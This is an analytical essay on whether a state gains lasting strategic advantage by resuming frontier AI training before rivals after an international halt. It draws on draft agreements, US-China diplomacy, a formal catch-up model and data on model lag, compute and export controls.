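# The strategic value of resuming frontier AI training before rival states

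## What it means to resume before rivals, and where the leading states stand

Staggered resumption means lifting a halt on frontier AI training for some states before others. Frontier training is the training of AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. In 2026 a small number of companies do it, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A halt would be an agreement among states to stop this training for a time. No such halt has ever been in force, so no state has resumed from one. Any estimate of the value of going first therefore has to draw on formal models, current data about the US and China, and earlier arms-control and environmental agreements. Published proposals describe what a halt would contain and how it might end, and official statements and news reports show how far the US and Chinese governments have got toward one.

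### What a halt would stop and what would go on

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public draft. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would stop large training runs and the research that makes training more effective.

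The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that no party could lawfully retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, by the same methods. Both models were far behind the frontier by late 2026.

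Capabilities would keep improving under a limit on run size, so the draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. After two more years of that, a run at the legal limit could do what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. To enforce the research restrictions, states would check on one another through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. The research restrictions still look weaker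 than the limit on run size, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require the building and power supply that a large cluster of chips needs.

During the halt, people could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Safety research would have to continue, since the draft agreement's conditions for ending the halt depend on years of it. Chip factories and data-centre builders would probably stay in business too. The draft would track new chips and require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility, but it would not scrap them. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Scher and colleagues concede that, with the chips already in place, a state that broke the agreement could move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the supply chain had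 been dismantled. They accepted this risk to keep today's AI in use.

The choice also matters for resumption. If construction continues through a halt of several years, states will have far more compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI) at the end of the halt than at the start. Training could then go faster in the first months after the halt than in the last months before it.

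### Staggered and simultaneous resumption

In a simultaneous resumption, the limits rise for every party on the same day. In a staggered resumption, one state (the first state) may train again while the others (the waiting states) may not. The head start is the number of months between when the first state may resume training and when the waiting states may.

If rival states resumed training on the same date, each would restart with the models, chips and researchers it had, so any capability gap between them (the difference in what their best models can do at the same moment) would remain. A head start would widen that gap if the leading state got it and narrow it if a trailing state did.

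Suppose China's best models are seven months behind America's when a halt begins, and neither country makes progress during the halt. If the US resumes six months before China and improves at its old pace, and China learns nothing from it in the meantime, the American lead will have grown from seven months to thirteen by the time China resumes. If China instead resumed seven months before the US, it would roughly close the gap.

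Almost every assumption in that sum is doubtful. American models might speed up the research that produces their successors, an effect known as recursive acceleration. Chinese labs might gain from whatever American labs publish, sell or fail to protect, which goes by the name of diffusion. And neither country would restart with the compute it had when it stopped. The value of going first therefore depends on three questions:

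1. How large a lead does a given head start produce?
2. How long does the lead last once the waiting states may train again, and is that long enough for the first state to do anything lasting with it?
3. How do the waiting states respond? They might wait, demand something in return, or train in secret while the agreement still forbids it.

The third answer depends heavily on the first two. A government that expects to be a few months behind for a year or so has little reason to risk a confrontation. But if it expects that whichever state resumes first will be able to dictate terms, it has a strong reason to break the agreement early, and its rivals know this when they negotiate.

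States could resume at different times even if nobody proposed a staggered order. If an agreement let each state resume when its own laboratories met a safety standard, some would meet it before others. The leading state might also make an early restart a condition of joining the agreement.

A third route is withdrawal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed how earlier treaties can end, from the Washington Naval Treaty through the nuclear and biological weapons treaties to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a single state may leave before the goal has been reached. If an AI agreement followed that pattern, its only written exit would be withdrawal by individual states.

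Withdrawal differs from an agreed order because the states left behind may not feel bound for long. But the notice period would work much like a short, fixed warning of a head start. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begins to build a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once could be training again by the time the newcomer was ready. Four months is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 agreements. It would also leave the other signatories little time to decide how to respond to the withdrawal.

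### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In a draft published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues call for the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They do not set an exact test for ending it. The conditions they suggest are an alignment research field (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a track record of several years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the US and China as its first members, so presumably neither could resume first without the other's consent. Because the development project would be globally monitored, Scher and colleagues seem to picture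 the restart as a shared effort, though they do not settle who would run it.

Finke describes how signatories could raise the same kind of limit. They would found a new organisation at the start of a fixed period. When the period ends, that organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely, and the limit would then rise in steps. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke pessimistically assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main deterrent to cheating, including after the restart, is the damage to a state's reputation.

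The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In that plan, the parties raise their limits together, so it is an example of simultaneous resumption.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", also from July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, put the number of signers at about 1,337, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic itself wants governments and companies to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier work if they need to.

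Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in November 2026 with an outline for legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. But if American labs observed the wait and Chinese labs did not, the US could lose two or three months of its lead each time the wait applied.

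None of these documents sets an order in which countries would resume training. The main text of the MIRI draft has no schedule of countries, Finke applies one limit to all signatories, and Plan A moves the parties together. The letter is a request for tools, and Amodei's outline covers what a government should require of its own companies. Readers therefore have to infer the effects of a staggered restart from parts of proposals designed for other purposes.

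### The United States and China

The US would enter a halt ahead of China. Finke puts its best models about seven months in front of China's, and it also has more compute. Washington is trying to keep that lead through controls on chip exports. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is still the second-tier H200. Chinese firms have ordered few of them while the country tries to build its own supply. Bessent thinks that effort is "probably many years behind", though he is not a neutral judge of American chip policy. In mid-November the Commerce Department also moved against the renting of computing power in data centres outside China, which is a way round the controls. Other countries are further back.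 Scher and colleagues guess that if only the US and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years, so a longer halt would need more members.

The US and China began holding regular talks on AI only in 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September to prepare for Xi's return visit, and at those talks the US proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

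At the Washington summit later that month, the United States and China formalized the arrangement as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, as Stan (2026) reported from the White House fact sheet in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts in the article saw some value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

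American officials' statements around the summit are more informative about a halt than the fact sheet is. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because they might cost the US its leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. An agreed order of resumption would need a body, or at least a procedure, with the authority to make a great power wait its turn. The American position in 2026 rules that out, and US officials want to protect their country's lead.

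In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a modest agenda for the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

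Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Reuters account describes the pledge but no session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

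The September agreement has produced a channel with undefined triggers and a plan to compare testing methods, neither of which limits training. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

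## How long a lead lasts when rivals can learn from the leader

How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly the waiting state learns from the first state's work once both are training again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this with a formal model of a leader and a follower. Test results going back to 2023 show the actual lag between American and Chinese AI models. Neither the formal model nor the test results show what happens when a leader stops training.

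### Four measures of a lead

People usually state a lead in months, but the months can count different things. Gan separates four measures:

- The capability gap is the difference in ability, on some numerical scale.
- The calendar lag is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now.
- Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.
- Keeping the lead means staying ahead until the leader reaches some end point. In Gan's model, that is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

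During a halt, these measures diverge. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind. Suppose both countries then stop training for two years while chip production continues.

| Measure | At the start | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (on Gan's index) | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Calendar lag | 6 months | 30 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| Does the leader keep the lead if both restart at full speed? | Yes | Yes |

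Neither country has trained anything for two years, so the gap is the same but the calendar lag has grown by two years. The follower is nevertheless closer to overtaking than it was, because it now has far more chips and a secret programme would reach the leader's frozen models in less than half the time. A negotiator who relied on the calendar lag would badly overrate the leader's position.

### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

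Gan assumes that the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and through diffusion it gains a fixed share δ of the remaining capability gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's total speed is a + δG, so it gains less from copying when the gap is smaller.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG

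The solution is an exponential decay:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T∗ = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. This is the core of Gan's Proposition 1.

Suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the leader stopped. The calendar lag is then the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its old speed, which is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. The ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion and rises without limit as diffusion grows. It reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplied u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress just before the leader stopped.

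One unit of capability is what the leader gained in a month before it stopped. When the leader stops, the follower is 6 units behind and gaining 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Over the next six months, the follower gains a little over 4 units, slowing throughout. It is then 1.9 units behind and gaining about 0.45 units a month, and it takes another six months to catch up.

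The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to this calculation. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example uses its own judgement for both the lag, four to eight months, and the catch-up time, roughly twelve. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. Nobody has measured δ either. Gan chose the value that makes the follower catch up in twelve months. That value is about 13% a month in the simple version above. In the full version, where research speeds up as chips and models improve, it is 10.6% a month, and diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

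For China, 81% looks too high. It implies that if the two had equally good models, the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that pace rises with the square root of compute, so a follower at 13% would have only 1.7% of the leader's compute, and China has much more than that. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between a leading lab on each side. By the square-root rule, Chinese research would then run at a third to a half of the American pace.

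Gan also ran cases with a stronger follower and the same six-month lag. The follower catches up in 9.1 months at 27% of the leader's pace, in 7.6 months at 42%, and in 6.0 months at 71% with no diffusion. If Chinese labs use their chips about as well as American labs do, they seem more likely to catch up in seven to nine months than in twelve.

### When the leader keeps moving

After a staggered resumption, the first state would not stop when the waiting state restarts. So let the leader advance at a steady speed ν. The gap now changes at ν − a − δG, and it moves toward the level where the three terms balance:

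G∗ = (ν − a)/δ

The difference between the actual gap and this resting level decays at the rate δ. This implies Gan's Proposition 2: a leader whose speed is at least *a* never loses its lead, while a slower leader eventually does unless it reaches the end point first.

If two countries' own research is equally fast (ν = a), the resting gap is zero, and everything a head start added wears off. At 10.6% a month, half of the capability gap closes in ln 2/0.106, or about 6.5 months, three quarters in 13 months, and nine tenths in about 22. With the 13% from the simple version, the half-life would be just over five months. A longer head start leaves a larger gap at every date, but the gap shrinks at the same percentage rate.

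If the leader's own research is faster, it keeps some of its lead permanently. The size of that lasting lead depends on ν, a and δ, not on the length of the head start. In the six-month example, the lasting lead is the six months that the leader had before anyone stopped. A head start would widen the gap for a year or two, and then it would return to six months.

This is the main reason to doubt that going first would by itself create a lasting lead. For the lead to last, the head start would have to change one of the three numbers, for instance by letting the first state's models take over AI research and raise ν.

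In Gan's model, a leader needs to spend little of its compute on research to stay narrowly ahead. A leader that normally spends half of its compute on research could cut that to 0.86% and never be overtaken, while at 0.5% the follower would pass it after about 20 months. But these figures depend on the follower being very weak, as described above. With Parrack's compute ratios, the same formula gives a minimum of roughly 6% to 14%. A leader at the minimum also has almost no catch-up time left, so even a brief stop would risk its lead.

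### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimated in 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

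Most later estimates are a little shorter. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's scale. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimated a gap of at least four months, with a median guess of six. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cited a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) four months behind.

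A few observers think the gap has closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this in a report after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* summarises the report.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with American models about two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some it had never published. In one of these, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

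Kimi K3's lag also depended on the benchmark. On a popular index weighted towards agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 measured a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Small differences in score can also correspond to long lags. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford's AI Index. The gap was under 3%, but only weeks later CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

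Epoch found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. But the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. Either the frontier had sped up or several strong models had come out close together. Thezvi favours the first explanation, arguing that the lag covers fewer months than before but more happens in each of them. If that's right, the calendar lag could shrink while the capability gap stayed the same or grew.

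China's lag is longer when projected forward than when measured back from Kimi K3, which was about five months behind. scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. The trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach its score in the last days of December, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after that launch. The trend for Chinese frontier models as a whole reaches it in March 2027, after eleven months. When Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, five to eight of those months remained. Anthropic's staff had also been using a version of Mythos Preview since February, so comparisons of released models understate the lead inside the labs.

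The lag may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, but Gan's figure of six months is well within the range of four to nine months that most of these estimates cover.

### Distillation, publication and theft

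Gan's δ lumps together several ways of learning from a leader, and they would respond differently to a staggered resumption.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers can have a similar effect. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation of its models to Chinese labs. In scaling01's view, some of the capability of Chinese models comes from distillation, but nobody outside the labs knows how much.

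Weak results on cyber tests are indirect and, in general, poor evidence of distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well below the newest American ones at hacking tasks, and the news site The Decoder suggested that distillation may be the reason. A distilled model might well be weak there, since American companies block many such requests and so leave less to copy. But GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber than overall, by about four months compared with six, according to CAISI. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, put its cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

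A follower can distil only from models it can query. If the first state to resume training kept its best models inside its own labs during its head start, it would prevent most distillation but give up the revenue from selling those models.

Published research flows in both directions. China produces 41% of the most influential AI papers, according to Stanford's index as reported by Caixin Global (2026), and American labs have adopted techniques that Chinese labs developed. Gan's equation includes diffusion only from leader to follower, so it leaves out what the leader learns from the follower. If the first state stopped publishing during its head start, it would protect its lead, but the waiting states might stop publishing as well.

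Theft could erase a lead suddenly rather than by a steady percentage each month. Parrack warns that stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copied algorithmic secrets could give China much or all of the American lead overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND Corporation study, Parrack says American labs are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state. A thief with the weights would have one strong model but would still need chips to run it and the know-how to build the next. Even so, a single theft late in the head start could wipe out most of the first state's gains. Researchers who change jobs also take know-how with them.

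Closing these channels would not gain the leader very much if it has stopped. Gan finds that halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Slowing diffusion has a far larger effect while both countries are moving. The resting gap is (ν − a)/δ, so halving δ doubles it, from six months to twelve in the simple version.

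Gan's equation can be used to check Anthropic's claim that acting against both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. By that equation, such a lead would require diffusion to fall by between a half and three quarters, or by less if Chinese research also slowed. The claim is therefore arithmetically reasonable, but it is unclear whether anyone could cut diffusion that far, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. The lead would also grow gradually, with the first half of the increase taking about ten months if diffusion were halved.

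### Whether Chinese progress follows American progress

Some advocates of slowing down argue that China depends so heavily on American models that an American pause would slow both countries. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. The newsletter essay *America First*, by mtslive, goes further and suggests that American restraint might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much quicker to arrange. mtslive acknowledges that the evidence is little more than a few social media posts.

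If this is right, Chinese labs would at first keep learning from existing American models during a pause, but their progress would slow as they had less left to copy. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower's speed falls by about 80% over the twelve months it takes to catch up, then stays at the speed of its own research.

The steady lag since 2023 fits this view but doesn't confirm it. A country that copies its rival will tend to stay a fixed distance behind, but so can a country that copies nothing, if its own research is fast enough. In Gan's model, a follower that copies nothing keeps pace six months behind if it has about half of the leader's compute. The two cases look the same in data on the lag, even though the catch-up time is twelve months with copying and six without.

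Compute offers a rough way to separate a follower's own progress from what it gains through diffusion. Under Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute could produce a little under half of the progress it needs to keep pace, and the rest would have to come from diffusion. Under Parrack's ratio for individual labs, only about a quarter would come from diffusion. These estimates leave out rented and smuggled chips, differences in skill, and the share of compute that each side spends on serving customers. Still, they suggest that diffusion matters a good deal and that Chinese labs could make substantial progress without it.

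Some results also count against the strongest form of the claim. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding tests. Sol had been out for only a week and Fable 5 for about five weeks, so Kimi K3's developers had little time to learn from either. Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up further research.

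On the popular index mentioned above, leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. scaling01 suggests that distillation may have helped, that catching up may be easier than leading, and that the Chinese labs may have trained for the tests the index uses.

So an American pause would probably gradually slow China but not stop it. The effect of a staggered resumption is harder to predict because the waiting state can gather knowledge before it can use it. Gan's follower closes a share of the gap every month because it is always training. A waiting state could spend the head start reading the first state's papers, studying its products and perhaps stealing its methods, then apply everything it learned to its first training run. It might then initially close much more than 10.6% of the gap a month, in which case the first state's lead would fade sooner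 than the 6.5-month half-life implies.

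## How compute, revenue, talent and data change the size of a lead

In Gan's model, a head start produces a lasting lead only if it changes how fast one side does its own research or how much the other side learns from it. Compute, money, skilled people and data largely set the speed of research. During a halt, chips would pile up with no frontier training to do, sales of existing models would probably continue, researchers would move to other work, and the supply of public text would grow for everyone. The evidence on all four inputs is mostly current data about American and Chinese companies. Gan's equations help convert that evidence into an estimate of the lead in months, and a case from nuclear weapons production shows how a long stop can affect skills.

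### The American advantage in compute

Parrack's estimate that the US has nine times China's compute is at the high end of recent figures. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, which is also a ratio of about seven to one.

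These figures depend on which chips count as China's. Epoch assigns a chip to the country where it ends up, so a data centre in Malaysia that rents to a Chinese company doesn't add to China's total. Smuggling also makes the chips harder to count. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

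Extra compute doesn't speed up research in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This is close to the 1.87 given by Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Parrack gives only a rough figure and Gan assumes the rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right.

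Recent growth gives a rough idea of how much compute the first state could add during a halt. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in that year. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

At Li's rate, a two-year halt would leave the first state with 6.8 times its old compute. By the square-root rule, its research would run 2.6 times as fast, so a six-month head start would bring as much progress as nearly 16 months did before the halt.

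That estimate is probably too high. Labs were also adding chips quickly before the halt, and they needed many of them just to keep up their pace, since each generation of models has tended to take more compute than the last. Chip orders might also fall once the labs had no frontier models to train. Still, a month of head start seems to be worth more after a long halt than after a short one.

### Three ways the advantage could fail

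Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute, and all of them apply to a staggered resumption.

China might pool its compute when the US can't. Several companies divide the American total, so any one American lab would have a smaller advantage over a pooled Chinese programme than the US has over China. If the largest American lab had a fifth of the American total, it would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China, but its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as the pooled programme's. A lab with a ninth of the American total would have no advantage.

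Parrack argues that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. A lab with a fifth of American compute would need to use 28% of its share, which is feasible but not small. Washington could also pool compute across labs, and a halt would give both governments time to arrange this. If only one government did so, comparing individual labs' compute would be a poor guide to what happened after training resumed.

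Export controls might fail while the US is holding back. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage in training over clusters of older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200. With enough Hoppers, Chinese labs could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at 50% extra cost, and the Institute expects the Chinese government to cover at least part of that. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, notes that China also has several times the electricity generation capacity of the US. Power is therefore less likely than chips to limit China.

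The US might also fall behind China by accident. Parrack's general case suggests that a country with much more compute can give up part of its lead and regain it. The US could do this, for instance, by setting its research budget at twice China's. An American lab six months behind but doing research 1.9 times as fast would catch up in just under seven months without copying anything. By the same reasoning, the US could let China resume first and recover fairly quickly, while China would find it much harder to recover from an American head start. This reasoning fails if the models a state builds during its head start greatly speed up its next round of research.

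### Chips and export controls during a halt

How the ratio changed during a halt would depend on Chinese chip production and on American controls. Chinese production looks very weak so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even under those assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are better and improving faster.

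In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cited lower figures for Huawei. Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the US. The chips that Nanos and colleagues traced to China provide as much compute as perhaps 400,000 B300s, if they are mostly H100s. On these figures, diverted American chips have given China more compute than Huawei would produce in 2026.

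Renting has been the other main source. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A Commerce Department rule has restricted this route since 19 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

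A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is far too few chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and linked sites count together towards the threshold. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

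That penalty affects future deliveries, so a data centre operator content with its existing chips could keep its Chinese customers for a while. The rule might therefore reduce China's compute slightly at first and more as those chips aged.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects the ratio to 2030 under two American policies. If Washington let Chinese firms rent compute from the large American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at seven in 2027 and fall by 2030 to five, or to three if Chinese chip production grew strongly. If Washington enforced strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdrew the licences for H200 sales, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027 and, by 2030, 17 with weak Chinese production or five with strong production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

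Gan's model can convert these ratios into months. If one unit is the leader's progress in one month, a follower with a ninth of the compute makes a third of a unit a month through its own research. If it stays six months behind, it must gain the other two thirds of a unit, or 11% of the six-unit gap, through diffusion each month. The table keeps that percentage fixed and changes only the ratio.

| Case | US-China compute ratio | US research speed relative to China's | Lasting US lead |
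|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate for 2026 | 9 | 3.0 | 6.0 months |
| 2030, strict controls, weak Chinese production | 17 | 4.1 | 6.8 months |
| 2030, strict controls, strong Chinese production | 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 months |
| 2030, loose controls, weak Chinese production | 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 months |
| 2030, loose controls, strong Chinese production | 3 | 1.7 | 3.8 months |

The ratio varies almost sixfold between these cases, but the lasting lead varies by only three months. Even a follower that did no research of its own would settle nine months behind, because it has more to copy the further it falls back. Halving diffusion would have a larger effect, doubling every lead in the table.

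Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. That seems right for a lab that can keep its discoveries to itself. If rivals learn them within a year or so, the advantage mostly gives the lab a steady lead that doesn't keep growing.

### Whether companies could afford to wait

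Anthropic's finances show most clearly what a halt would do to a frontier lab. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune took these figures from a securities filing and reported them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or almost 60% of revenue.

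A lab that halted frontier training would still sell its existing models, and for some months it might even sell more of their output. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A lab that stopped training could use the freed computing power to meet more of that demand.

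*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative lab that uses 64% of its compute for research to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. The paper's proposed slowdown would cut research to 19% and raise the customers' share to 51%. The lab could then serve about 2.7 times as much demand with the same chips.

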